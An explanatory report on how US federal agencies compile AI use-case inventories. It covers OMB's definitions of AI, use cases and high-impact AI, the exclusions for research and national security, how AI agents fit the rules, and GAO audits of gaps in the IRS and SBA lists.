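# How definitions of AI systems and AI agents in government inventories decide what is overseen

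## What is a government AI inventory, and why do its definitions matter?

A government AI inventory is a list of the artificial intelligence (AI) that a government uses or plans to use. Governments usually publish these lists, which some call registers. In the United States, each federal agency outside defence and intelligence compiles an inventory at least once a year and sends it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies what to report and which safeguards to apply. OMB publishes the combined lists. The 2025 edition covers more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, five times the number of uses in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study that draws on the inventories and interviews with federal technologists.

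Agencies count use cases, not products or models. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work. An agency that uses one language model to summarise public comments and to sort medical records therefore has two use cases, while a tool that combines four models to do one job may be a single entry. Each entry gives the name of the use, the problem it addresses, the AI's outputs, any vendor, and the project's stage, from development to retirement. It also gives the agency's answer to a multiple-choice question about whether the use is high-impact.

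Most of the consequences depend on whether a use is labeled high-impact. The current rules come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), OMB's memorandum M-25-21. It defines high-impact AI as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, health, safety or access to government services. An agency must test such AI before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards, train the people who operate it, and give the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. OMB calls these duties minimum risk management practices. An agency that does not meet them must stop using the AI, unless its chief AI officer has waived a requirement. An inventory entry without the high-impact label brings none of these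 duties and only records that the use exists.

Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who maintains the inventory and sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact. So the agency that wants a tool also applies the definitions to it. Outside checks come later, when OMB reviews what agencies submit. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has also examined the early lists. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a December 2023 audit that found incomplete and inaccurate data. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, read the lists too. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of the agency's high-impact uses, as FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Journalists, researchers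 and campaigners depend on the published version. John Davisson, an attorney at the privacy group EPIC, told FedScoop that nobody gets the full picture without knowing every AI use now in effect, and that disclosure therefore has to come first.

### How the US requirement developed

President Trump created the inventory requirement in December 2020 when he signed Executive Order 13960, titled *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020). The order told agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, share the lists with one another and publish the non-sensitive part every year. Agencies began publishing inventories in June 2022, according to Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases*, and Congress made them a statutory requirement that December with the Advancing American AI Act. Under President Biden, OMB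 added safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI in its March 2024 memorandum M-24-10. In its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), OMB also requested metrics on uses that agencies did not have to list individually. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 and merged the two risk labels into "high-impact", which applies when an AI's output is a principal basis for an outcome, rather than when the AI controls or significantly influences the outcome, as under the Biden-era test. Much of the existing system remained after the change of president, including the inventories and the chief AI officers, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* pointed out.

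On 29 September 2026 President Trump changed the vocabulary again, ordering agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than statutes. The Commerce Department's list is now called the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms in use on the websites of the State and Energy departments. The order did not change the law. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that it gives "super intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in one section of the US Code. OMB's 2025 inventory instructions take their definition from elsewhere, so the new name alone does not change what the inventories include. However, the order also called for draft legislation within 60 days, covering a federal definition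 of "super intelligence" and possible changes to existing statutory references to AI. Such changes could affect what the inventories include.

### From definition to safeguard

Whether a piece of software is subject to safeguards depends on five decisions. Officials have to decide whether the software counts as AI, whether this use of it counts as a separate use case, whether an exclusion applies, whether the use is high-impact, and whether the public can see the inventory entry. OMB does not set an order for these decisions, and an agency may well make them in a different one, but any of them can remove a system from somebody's view. For example, a hypothetical benefits agency would face these decisions if it had software that flags claims as possible fraud.

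The software counts as AI if it meets the definition in Section 238(g) of a 2018 defence law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, read together with some technical notes in M-25-21. Those notes exclude any system that runs only on rules people wrote, including robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps across applications. An agency could flag claims with such rules or with a statistical model, and a claimant whose payment stops could not tell which it used. If a programmer at the agency wrote a rule to flag every claim whose bank account appears on three other claims, the rule does not count as AI, and the agency does not have to list it, however many payments it holds up. A statistical model that learned from old cases which claims to flag is AI, even if it is very small, because OMB tells agencies that no system is too simple to qualify.

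A fraud flag may come from a learned model inside a vendor's case-management package. OMB expects agencies to report AI embedded in other systems as well as stand-alone tools. But somebody has to notice that the package contains a model and write an entry about flagging fraud. If the entry describes the package as claims-processing software, the agency may never make a separate decision about the fraud flag.

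OMB's inventory rules exempt AI in national security systems and in the intelligence agencies, as well as AI for basic or applied research. They also let agencies certify twenty common commercial uses, such as drafting documents or sorting email, by category instead of one by one, which OMB calls consolidated reporting. Fraud detection is not on that list, so the agency is more likely to leave its model out by using the research exemption. If its analysts run the model on last year's claims to study patterns of fraud, they can call it research and not report it. They lose the exemption once the purpose is to build a tool for the agency, or once the model significantly influences what happens to individual claimants. Deciding when a study has become a tool takes judgement, and the analysts may be the only people who know that it has.

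OMB presumes that AI used to detect fraudulent use of government services is high-impact. An official can rebut the presumption in writing, most naturally by arguing that an investigator looks at every flagged claim, so the flag is not a principal basis for the decision. If that argument stands, the entry stays in the inventory, but the agency no longer has to test, assess and monitor the system or offer an appeal. The 2025 inventories contain 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventories, says in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that many agencies gave "principal basis" as the reason, and she considers the test extremely narrow. OMB also presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more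 AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category.

Finally, the agency decides whether to publish the entry. It may withhold an entry if disclosure would conflict with the law, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, but not to avoid embarrassment. An agency might withhold a fraud model, for example, because describing how it works could help people evade it. OMB would still receive the entry and the safeguards would still apply, but claimants, reporters and researchers would have no way of knowing that the model existed.

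A "no" at each of these points ends a different kind of scrutiny and leaves a different amount of documentation. An agency that decides a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact must record that decision in writing and publish a summary of it to the extent the law allows. Neither M-25-21 nor the 2025 reporting guidance requires a similar record when an official concludes that a tool is not AI or that an experiment is only research. An auditor who doubts a risk rating can start from the inventory entry, but one who suspects that a system is missing from the inventory has to find the system first.

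What an inventory counts can greatly affect its total. NASA reported 18 use cases for 2024 and 425 for 2025, but a NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or actual use of AI. The reporting had changed, and the 2025 inventory included research and development uses that the 2024 one had left out. Readers of the 2024 inventory could not learn about those projects from it, though by NASA's account much of the work was already going on. A rising total is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that the government is using more AI.

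### Being on the list and being overseen

For most entries, being listed in the inventory is not evidence that a system is under control. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, about 12% of the total. The minimum practices impose no duties on the other 88%, although privacy law, security authorisation and the other rules for federal information systems still apply to them.

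Even when an agency labels a use high-impact, its inventory may not show what precautions it took. An agency with a deployed high-impact use has to answer nine further questions on OMB's form, including ones about testing, impact assessment, independent review and appeals. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information. An agency may have run a test and still left the field blank. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described its precautions in more detail in 2024, and that it might be taking the same care now but publishing less about it. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is, and Friedler said the missing detail left her with much less confidence.

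A system can also be subject to safeguards without appearing in an inventory. The Department of Defense does not have to inventory its individual use cases, but M-25-21 still requires it to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI that is not part of a national security system. The legal duty to apply safeguards depends on what the AI does, so an agency that forgets to list a high-impact tool still owes its claimants an appeal. In practice, though, people outside the agency would need the inventory to find out that the duty exists.

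### What an AI agent does differently

The fraud model above takes in a claim and returns a score, and a person or another program acts on the score. Similarly, a chatbot returns text when someone types a question, and the reader decides what to do next. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, accounts or other software. Given the goal of clearing the week's suspicious claims, an agent at the benefits agency might open each file, query a bank database, write to the claimant for a missing document, read the reply, and then release the payment or put a hold on it. Unlike robotic process automation, the agent does not follow steps that someone wrote out in advance, although the two can look alike to someone watching the screen. Definitions vary a good deal in how much independence software must have to count as an agent.

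The notes to the AI definition in M-25-21 cover fully autonomous, partially autonomous and non-autonomous systems, with or without human oversight, so under that wording an agent that runs on a language model is AI. The memorandum also warns of risks from AI that performs a background task or silently declines to act, where it may not be apparent that a decision took place. However, neither it nor the 2025 reporting guidance defines an agent, and both use units that suit a tool with one purpose. The benefits agency's agent corresponds with claimants, searches financial records and stops payments in a single afternoon, so officials would have to decide whether it is one use case or several. If they list it as an office assistant that drafts letters, they will probably not label it high-impact. It is hard to see how they could avoid that label if they list it as a system that puts holds on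 benefits, because the agent's output is then itself the action against the claimant.

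## What must US federal agencies list, and what may they leave out?

To decide whether a tool like that agent belongs in the inventory, an official works from OMB's seven pages of reporting instructions for 2025. The instructions don't define AI themselves but refer to Section 238(g) of the 2018 defence law and the notes in M-25-21, so the official has to read all three documents together.

### The definition of AI

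Section 238(g) is a list, which OMB reproduced in full in its 2024 guidance. Under it, artificial intelligence includes:

1. a system that works in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves when it receives data;
2. a system, in software, hardware or some other form, that solves tasks calling for human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
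3. a system designed to think or act like a human, such as a cognitive architecture or a neural network;
4. a set of techniques, machine learning among them, meant to approximate a cognitive task;
5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, deciding and acting.

Because the list opens with the word "includes", a system needs to fit only one item, and most modern systems fit several. A large language model learns from data, communicates, runs on a neural network and uses machine learning. Congress included software agents by name in the fifth item, years before companies began to sell agents built on language models.

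On its own, the second part of the definition would cover a great deal of ordinary software. For example, a program that schedules hospital shifts does planning that a person used to do, whether it learned from data or a programmer wrote every rule. OMB's four notes in M-25-21 settle most such cases. The first lists fields that count as AI: machine learning in its various forms, reinforcement learning, transfer learning and generative AI. The second excludes robotic process automation, other systems defined only by human rules, and systems that learn only by repeating exactly what they observed, such as a recorded macro.

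The word "only" in the second note limits the exclusion to systems that run purely on rules. Suppose an agency has a workflow that uses rules to copy information from scanned forms into a database, but uses a learned model to read the handwriting. The exclusion doesn't cover this workflow as a whole. M-25-21 applies to the functions that implement AI or rely on it, rather than to the whole information system, so the agency should list the handwriting reader and whatever depends on it, and may leave out the rest.

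The third note, that no system is too simple to be AI, covers models that have few parameters, are of a basic type or learned from little data. Some cases are still hard to settle, such as a scoring sheet that adds up points for an applicant's income, debts and late payments. The sheet is a set of rules written by people if a committee chose the points, but it is probably AI if an analyst fitted them to past cases by regression, even though the arithmetic is the same. OMB does not explain how to treat points that an analyst fitted years ago and a programmer then typed into ordinary code.

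Under the fourth note, the definition covers systems with any degree of autonomy. Without this note, an agency might read the phrase about oversight in the first part of the definition as a condition, and argue that a tool with a person in charge is not AI.

The official definition of AI did not change with the administration. The notes in M-25-21 match the ones OMB quoted in 2024 word for word, except for one comma. A new definition therefore does not explain any growth in an agency's list between 2024 and 2025.

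### What counts as an entry

Once an agency has identified its AI, it must divide it into use cases. The purposes that OMB lists in its definition, from advancing the agency's mission to benefiting the public, cover nearly everything an agency does. The word "specific" is harder to apply. OMB counts each specific scenario as one use case, and a chatbot available to all employees can have as many scenarios as they think of. FedScoop reported that in April 2026 Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* had already called it unclear how inventories would handle employees who find their own uses for such tools. OMB has no rule on how finely to divide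 a chatbot's uses, so two agencies with the same chatbot can report different numbers in good faith.

Agencies list an AI use as pre-deployment when they start to develop or acquire it, as a pilot during a limited trial, and as deployed when it supports their actual work. After an agency stops using it, the agency must list it once more as retired. The published total is therefore much larger than the number of uses in operation. FedScoop reported that about 9% of the 2025 entries were retired, and Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were still in pre-deployment or pilot.

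Some short-lived tools fit none of the four stages. OMB defines a retired use as one that the agency reported the year before and has since stopped. A tool that an agency buys in February and drops in October was in no earlier inventory and is not in operation when the next one is due. OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists during the year, which would add some of these tools, but it does not require routine updates.

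Agencies can also remove old entries sooner now. In 2024 they had to keep retired uses on the list and mark them as no longer in use, but the 2025 rules let them delete these entries after one year. In both years OMB also let agencies remove entries that no longer met the criteria for inclusion. FedScoop pointed out that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service that can match faces, was in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 one. If the FBI had merely stopped using it, the 2024 inventory should have listed it as no longer in use. Readers could not tell whether officials had decided that the entry no longer met the criteria or had simply left it out.

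OMB says agencies should err on the side of inclusion when in doubt. But the same sentence makes an exception for the listed exclusions, so an official who is unsure whether an experiment counts as applied research could read it as a reason to list the experiment or to leave it out.

Pilots should cause less doubt, since OMB wants them listed whatever their risk. Yet the Small Business Administration's inspector general found in September 2026 that the agency's inventory lacked a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, as FedScoop reported. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, but that would not excuse leaving it out. It may have been missing because it started too late. The agency signed a contract for a fraud-prevention pilot, possibly the same one, in January 2026, after OMB's December deadline for submissions. However, the agency did not publish its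 inventory until March.

### Defence, intelligence and national security

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not submit inventories, an exemption that OMB confirmed to Government Executive (2026). For 2024, OMB required the Pentagon to publish aggregate metrics about its AI uses, but the 2025 guidance does not. As a result, the inventory process no longer gives the public even a rough idea of how much AI the department uses. If its chief AI officer waives a safeguard for a high-impact use, the Pentagon must still publish a summary of the waiver to the extent the law allows.

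Civilian departments can leave out some of their AI for the same reasons. Several contain intelligence offices, and any agency may omit AI that is part of a national security system. Broadly, that legal term covers systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, and systems that hold classified information. The exemption depends on where the agency uses the AI, so a department that runs the same translation model on a classified network and in a visa office has to list only the visa office's use.

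Some bodies fall outside the rules because they are not "agencies". OMB's definition includes independent regulators, which Executive Order 13960 had left out. It excludes the GAO, the Federal Election Commission, and government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including laboratories engaged in national defence research. An agency must still list AI that a third party develops or buys on its behalf. The listing requirement for a model built at a contractor-run laboratory may therefore depend on whether the laboratory built it for the parent department or for its own research.

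According to Brookings, the inventories also do not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation that the Trump administration launched in early 2025. No written exclusion accounts for this gap, and OMB's guidance does not mention DOGE.

### Research, and how it moves the count

OMB narrowed the research exclusion in its 2025 guidance. In 2024 agencies could leave out research and development as a whole, under a budget definition broad enough to include devising new applications of existing knowledge. The 2025 guidance exempts only basic research, which seeks knowledge of underlying principles with no application in mind, and applied research, which looks for ways to achieve a specific practical aim. Development is no longer exempt as such, so agencies must now list research meant to build a tool for their own use. As in 2024, the exemption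 does not cover research AI that significantly influences outcomes for individuals or that has an approved agreement to move it into operations.

The exclusion covers AI that agencies use to carry out research, even if the software is not experimental. An agency would not have to list a mature commercial model that one of its biologists uses every day to predict protein structures. If the same biologist began building a tool for the agency's drug reviewers, the agency would have to list that project.

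M-25-21 also excludes research, with an exception only for applications that the agency intends to use. An agency would therefore have to list in its inventory an experiment that significantly influences what happens to individuals but isn't meant to produce such an application, even though the memorandum and its safeguards would not apply to it.

NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries to 425, an increase the agency attributed to reporting rather than new use, which shows how much the rule can matter. A NASA spokeswoman said most of the agency's AI systems were still in research or discovery phases. FedScoop found that the new entries made science the most common topic in the federal inventory.

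They also affect the growth rate that politicians and reporters quote. Government Executive put the 2025 total at 3,611, a 105% increase over 1,757 uses in 2024. The 2024 figure was about the number OMB first published in December 2024, when several agencies were struggling to meet the deadline. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives an updated 2024 total of 2,133, which makes the increase 69%. Excluding NASA from both years lowers it to about 51%. Some of the remaining growth may also come from better reporting rather than new AI. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the overall increase was probably due to both better reporting and more use, as well as to NASA.

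The Energy Department's count has swung with less explanation. Its list grew in 2023, which the department attributed to a clarification of what counted as research and development. The list shrank the next year, then grew by 330% to 340 entries in 2025, which implies about 80 in 2024. FedScoop reports no explanation from the department for the latest increase. New uses may account for some of it, but the narrower research exclusion would have raised the count anyway. Contractors also run most of the department's national laboratories, so people can disagree about how much of the labs' work belongs on its list.

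### Consolidated reporting

The 20 common uses that agencies can certify by category are mostly office work:

| Kind of work | Uses that agencies may certify by category |
|---|---|
| Meetings and time | Scheduling internal meetings and reminders; logging time spent on tasks; transcribing or summarising virtual meetings and interviews |
| Reading and writing | Producing first drafts; improving written text; using AI tools in word processors; summarising long reports; making charts; curating news |
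| Public affairs | Editing images and videos; scheduling and managing social media posts |
| Information technology | Generating code; managing or implementing security controls; handling help-desk tickets; searching agency information; sorting incoming email; unlocking devices by face recognition |
| Travel and supplies | Planning routes; finding and booking accommodation; identifying items in a storeroom |

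For each of these, an agency certifies to OMB that the use exists and includes it in a published list. It does not have to fill in the fields about vendor, data, outputs or stage, and it can report a use once even if many offices share it. A reader therefore cannot tell a trial by five people from a tool that the whole department relies on. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, has separate files of individual and consolidated uses for 2025, but only a file of individual uses for 2024.

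OMB takes this approach because it considers a separate report for every instance of AI in off-the-shelf software unworkable, but says its legal obligations do not allow agencies to omit such uses entirely. The law is less clear on this than OMB suggests. The Advancing American AI Act, which made inventories a statutory duty, defines "AI system" to exclude common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation. Both examples appear among OMB's 20 categories. OMB has in effect asked for more than that definition would require, perhaps because the inventory lists use cases rather than AI systems.

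Most of the categories describe a task without limiting the tool or what depends on it. "Generating code using AI" covers both an analyst's spreadsheet formula and a rewrite of the software that pays pensions. Security controls could mean a spam filter or a program that automatically cuts off users' access. OMB's explanation refers to commercial products, but most of the individual categories do not, so it is unclear whether the categories cover a summarising tool that an agency built itself.

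A high-impact use needs its own entry even if it fits one of the categories. This rule protects against the worst omissions if officials apply it. For example, an official has to judge the risk of using AI to summarise an asylum interview before deciding whether that use needs its own entry. If the official files it under the category for transcribing and summarising interviews, the public list would not show that the interviews concerned asylum.

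### Withheld entries and missing details

Agencies can also keep individually reported uses off the public list. OMB tells them to remove as little as possible, so if only one detail is sensitive, the rest of the entry should appear. Agencies should not withhold a system just because the public never encounters it.

In 2024 OMB also made withholding easier to check by requiring agencies to justify why they could not share a use and to publish aggregate metrics on the uses they withheld. The 2025 guidance has neither requirement. Only an agency that has waived safeguards for a withheld use must publish how many such uses it has and how many requirements it waived for each. Otherwise, someone reading an agency's list cannot tell whether it withheld any uses, or how many.

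Even a complete entry contains less than it used to. FedScoop compared the two years' forms and found that agencies no longer give contract identifiers, which had let readers connect an AI use to federal purchasing records. They now name the vendor, if there is one. For the riskiest uses, agencies are also no longer asked whether the people affected receive notice or can opt out, whether the model performs differently across demographic groups, or whether the tool can act without human intervention. The last question would have helped identify agents, although the 2025 form does include a question about the type of AI. Agencies must now also say what problem the AI is meant to solve, and link to its privacy impact assessment if that is public.

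### The 2026 inventory

No instructions for the 2026 inventory were publicly known by early December 2026, but agencies may already be working to new rules that outsiders cannot see. OMB circulated its first version of the 2025 guidance inside the government in June 2025 without publishing it, and FedScoop obtained a copy. In earlier years, anyone could read the rules online. The 2025 deadlines also slipped, from November and December to late December and January, after a 43-day government shutdown. The most recent public evidence suggests continuity. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general was still measuring the agency against M-25-21, and recommended that it set up a process to collect AI uses from all its offices and update the list at least once a year.

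## How complete are the US federal inventories?

Nobody can tell whether an inventory is complete without comparing it with other sources. Contracts can reveal AI that an agency bought, interviews can identify tools that staff never reported, and an agency's internal list may include entries that it kept off the public one. These sources are incomplete too. A contract may describe a supplier's service without mentioning the software behind it, officials can only report the tools they know about, and an internal list depends on what each office told the people who compiled it. A comparison can therefore prove that an inventory is missing at least a certain number of uses, but it can't prove that the inventory is complete.

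### The early audits

For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched the public record for AI inventories from up to 220 agencies. They searched in October and November 2022, nearly two years after President Trump ordered agencies to publish inventories. Nearly half of the agencies had published none. Some of these demonstrably used machine learning, so a lack of AI cannot explain every missing inventory. The researchers relied on public documents, so they would have missed any inventory that an agency sent to OMB but did not publish. They recommended that future rules specify which agencies must comply, which applications count as AI and how to interpret an agency's failure to respond.

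GAO's December 2023 review of the inventories sent to OMB covered 23 large civilian agencies, 20 of which had listed a total of 1,241 AI uses for fiscal year 2022. Five of the 20 had given complete information about every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Thirteen had left out required details, such as a project's stage or the office responsible for it, and four had listed some uses twice. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave "FDA approved" as a stage. Its officials said that the choices on the form did not fit their projects and did not include "other".

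Many of the errors made the lists too long. Nine agencies included 277 research and development uses, more than a fifth of the total, although the instructions at the time excluded such uses. The departments of State and Homeland Security listed uses that they later decided were not AI, and State removed 15 of its 71 uses for that reason.

The five agencies with complete entries were the Justice and Education departments, the Social Security Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the National Science Foundation. Together they had listed only 19 uses. GAO was checking whether agencies had filled in their entries properly and whether the entries belonged on the list, so an agency could do well with a very short list. The Justice Department did well with four uses in 2022, and two years later it listed 240, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025).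 Many of those tools may have been new, but it is hard to believe that the department had only four in 2022.

In 2023, GAO recorded the Small Business Administration (SBA) as one of three agencies that reported having no AI uses. GAO learned in a later audit that the SBA had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes.

In February 2024 GAO published a narrower review of how the Department of Homeland Security used AI for cybersecurity. The department's inventory listed two such uses, and officials told GAO that one of them was not AI. Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole inventory, but the department also acknowledged that its reviews of uses before listing them did not confirm that they were AI. That weakness affected every entry. In March 2024 the department sent GAO its 2023 inventory in response to the earlier criticism,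 and GAO found that gaps remained.

### The tax agency

From April 2024 to March 2026, GAO looked much more closely at one agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. GAO examined the IRS's internal inventory and the entries that its parent department, the Treasury, had published. It also reviewed documents and interviewed officials responsible for tools that seemed to be missing.

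The IRS's internal inventory contained 126 active uses in June 2025. The IRS had marked 65 as sensitive, exempt research, or both. OMB's rules allow agencies to keep such uses off the public list, so these 65 are not omissions if the IRS marked them correctly. The IRS could publish the other 61, but only 25 of them appeared as individual entries in the 2025 inventory that the Treasury released in January 2026. IRS officials told GAO that the offices running some of the remaining 36 had asked to withhold them, and that the Treasury had withheld some itself. A few may be among the common commercial uses that agencies certify by category.

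So the public could see individual entries for only about a fifth of the uses on the internal list. The gap was also large the year before, when the IRS had 107 uses on its internal list and 49 on the public one. OMB's consolidated inventory listed 54 for the entire Treasury Department, about half the number the IRS alone had recorded internally.

The IRS was also slow to add AI uses to its internal inventory. It reported 10 uses in August 2022, but it had already started work on 43 others that it did not add to the internal inventory until 2023 or later. Some of these may have been exempt research or too sensitive to publish. Even so, the first list covered only a small part of the AI that the agency was building or using. In November 2022 the IRS began work on a tool to identify users of its systems who might be insider threats, but it did not add the tool to the inventory until June 2025.

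GAO also found AI uses that were missing from the internal list. ID.me, a private company, used AI, including biometric technology, to verify taxpayers' identities for the IRS. IRS officials said they had not known that the service used AI. After GAO raised the problem in June 2025, the IRS began adding two entries for ID.me. Several tools used by the agency's Criminal Investigation unit were also missing. They gather online information to help build criminal cases. The unit's officials told GAO they planned to submit seven additional uses.

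Nobody had searched systematically for omissions beyond the nine known ones, which are few compared with the 126 listed uses. An IRS procurement official told GAO that the agency had not examined thousands of contracting documents for AI. The known omissions also involve some of the agency's more consequential work. A taxpayer whose identity check fails may be unable to use an online account, and OMB presumes that several kinds of law-enforcement AI are high-impact. An agency cannot decide whether such a tool needs safeguards if it doesn't know about the tool.

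Existing entries were often incomplete. GAO found at least one problem in 62 of them. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage, so readers could not tell whether those tools were running.

In February 2026, while the IRS had GAO's report for comment, it issued a new policy with more detail about contracted and sensitive AI. It also agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include searching existing contracts for AI and checking the quality of entries. GAO lists all eight as open and expected an update from the IRS in fall 2026.

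### The Small Business Administration

The SBA published its first inventory on 12 March 2026, more than five years after the executive order and six weeks after that year's deadline. Its officials gave GAO a different explanation for each period, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026).

The Small Business Administration (SBA) was using a loan-fraud tool that it should have reported for 2021 to 2023, but officials said the agency had believed it had nothing to report. They said they had missed the tool because they had not asked about AI outside the Office of the Chief Information Officer. In 2024 the agency introduced a central form on which every office could report its uses of AI.

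The new form evidently produced results, since the SBA gave GAO an internal list of 21 uses for 2024. The agency had promised on its website to publish an inventory by December 2024, but it never did. Officials could not tell GAO why, whether anyone had sent the list to OMB, or whether any internal policy had governed the process. The staff responsible had left without documenting their decisions. The SBA had already identified and listed these uses, so a better definition of AI would not have helped.

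In March 2025 the SBA paused all its AI while new leaders reviewed it. Officials said that by then every use on the 2024 list had been paused or decommissioned, or had never gone into operation. The inventory the agency finally published listed seven newer uses with operational dates in 2025, but officials told GAO that these were still in early development and had no end users.

The 21 older uses may never appear in a public inventory, because OMB counts a use as retired only if the agency reported it the year before, and the SBA cannot show that it reported these uses to anyone. GAO recommended that the SBA assign responsibility for the inventory and document how it makes inventory decisions. The SBA agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

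### Why uses go missing

At the IRS, the best-documented cause of gaps in the inventory is that officials do not know about their suppliers' AI. About 80% of the AI uses in the agency's June 2025 inventory involved a contractor in some way. Procurement officials told GAO that contracts specify the performance or outcome the agency wants, not the technology, so a search for the phrase "AI" could miss some tools. One official who had tried keyword searches still thought they were feasible. The IRS also had contract-management software with an AI feature for searching the full text of contracts, and had listed it in the inventory. As of May 2025, procurement officials had no plans to search existing contracts for AI.

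Some officials knew that their tools used AI but not that the inventory rules applied to contractors' products. After the IRS began telling people this, it added 10 existing contracted uses to its inventory between December 2024 and June 2025. OMB has told agencies to make vendors disclose their use of AI when appropriate, but in December 2025 the IRS was still waiting for the Treasury to explain how to carry out the new purchasing rules.

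This evidence comes from a single agency, but others depend on suppliers too. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the deployed uses in the 2025 inventories, counting only uses for which agencies gave that information. The figure covers only tools that somebody noticed, so it doesn't measure how many other supplier tools agencies have missed.

Unclear definitions explain less of what is missing. Officials did not argue that the tool wasn't AI in any of the IRS and SBA omissions for which GAO identified a cause. Criminal Investigation officials told GAO that OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial AI tools. They found the 2025 instructions clearer and planned to add their seven uses, which suggests that better wording can help. But their confusion was about which AI they had to report. The IRS's own policies already required offices to report all AI, although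 they did not specifically mention contracted tools.

Arguments about what counts as AI are easier to find among entries that agencies added by mistake, such as the 15 that State removed. Changes in the rules may also have moved some entries on and off the lists. IRS officials called the definition of AI a moving target and said that changing requirements had delayed some entries. GAO gives the example of regression models, a basic statistical technique. Agencies had to include all of them in 2023, regardless of complexity, but not in 2024. This could easily have confused officials, since OMB also noted in its 2024 guidance that no system is too simple to be AI.

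Secrecy explains much of the difference between the IRS's internal and public lists, but there is weaker evidence that secrecy also keeps uses off internal lists. Criminal Investigation officials told GAO only that they "might" have left uses out to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. GAO replied that the IRS could describe such tools in general terms in the main inventory and keep a separate, detailed list for sensitive ones. In the fiscal 2022 inventories, GAO counted 353 of agencies' 1,241 uses as undisclosed, and the Energy Department published none of its 117. However, GAO counted a use as undisclosed whenever an agency failed to answer the question about releasing it, so agencies may not have meant to withhold all 353.

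Weak administration explains almost all of the problem at the SBA. The agency first failed to ask its offices about AI and then failed to publish what they reported. Turnover made this worse, as the agency's chief information officer changed several times early in the second Trump administration, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. In 2022, Lawrence and colleagues had blamed similar problems across the government on vague mandates and a lack of expertise, committed leadership and staff.

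At the IRS, weak administration mostly reduced the quality of the entries. The team that runs the inventory lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025 and suspended its quality reviews. It began to accept entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit, because officials preferred a partial entry to none. That was probably sensible for such a small team, but it left some entries with too little information to judge the tool's risk. GAO does not attribute the absence of the ID.me and criminal-investigation tools from the inventory to the staff cuts.

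### What the yearly totals count

Journalists and officials often use the total number of entries to measure how much AI the government uses. The published totals cover different groups of agencies and follow different rules:

| Inventory | Uses | Agencies | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 1,241 | 20 | Uses that large civilian agencies reported to OMB, 888 of them public |
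| 2023 | 710 | 21 | Public uses |
| 2024, first count | 1,757 | 37 | Public uses in December 2024 |
| 2024, updated count | 2,133 | 41 | Public uses by 23 January 2025, after late submissions |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 or 56 | Individually reported public uses by April 2026 |

The apparent fall after 2022 is weak evidence of how much AI agencies were using. The 2022 total includes 353 uses that agencies did not make public, as well as research that should have been left out. NASA and the Commerce Department, which both wrongly included research, supplied more than half of the 1,241 entries. By 2024, NASA's list had shrunk from 390 uses to 18 and Commerce's from 285 to 57. NASA's list then rose to 425 when its reporting changed. The 2025 total is about five times the 2023 total but only about three times the 2022 total.

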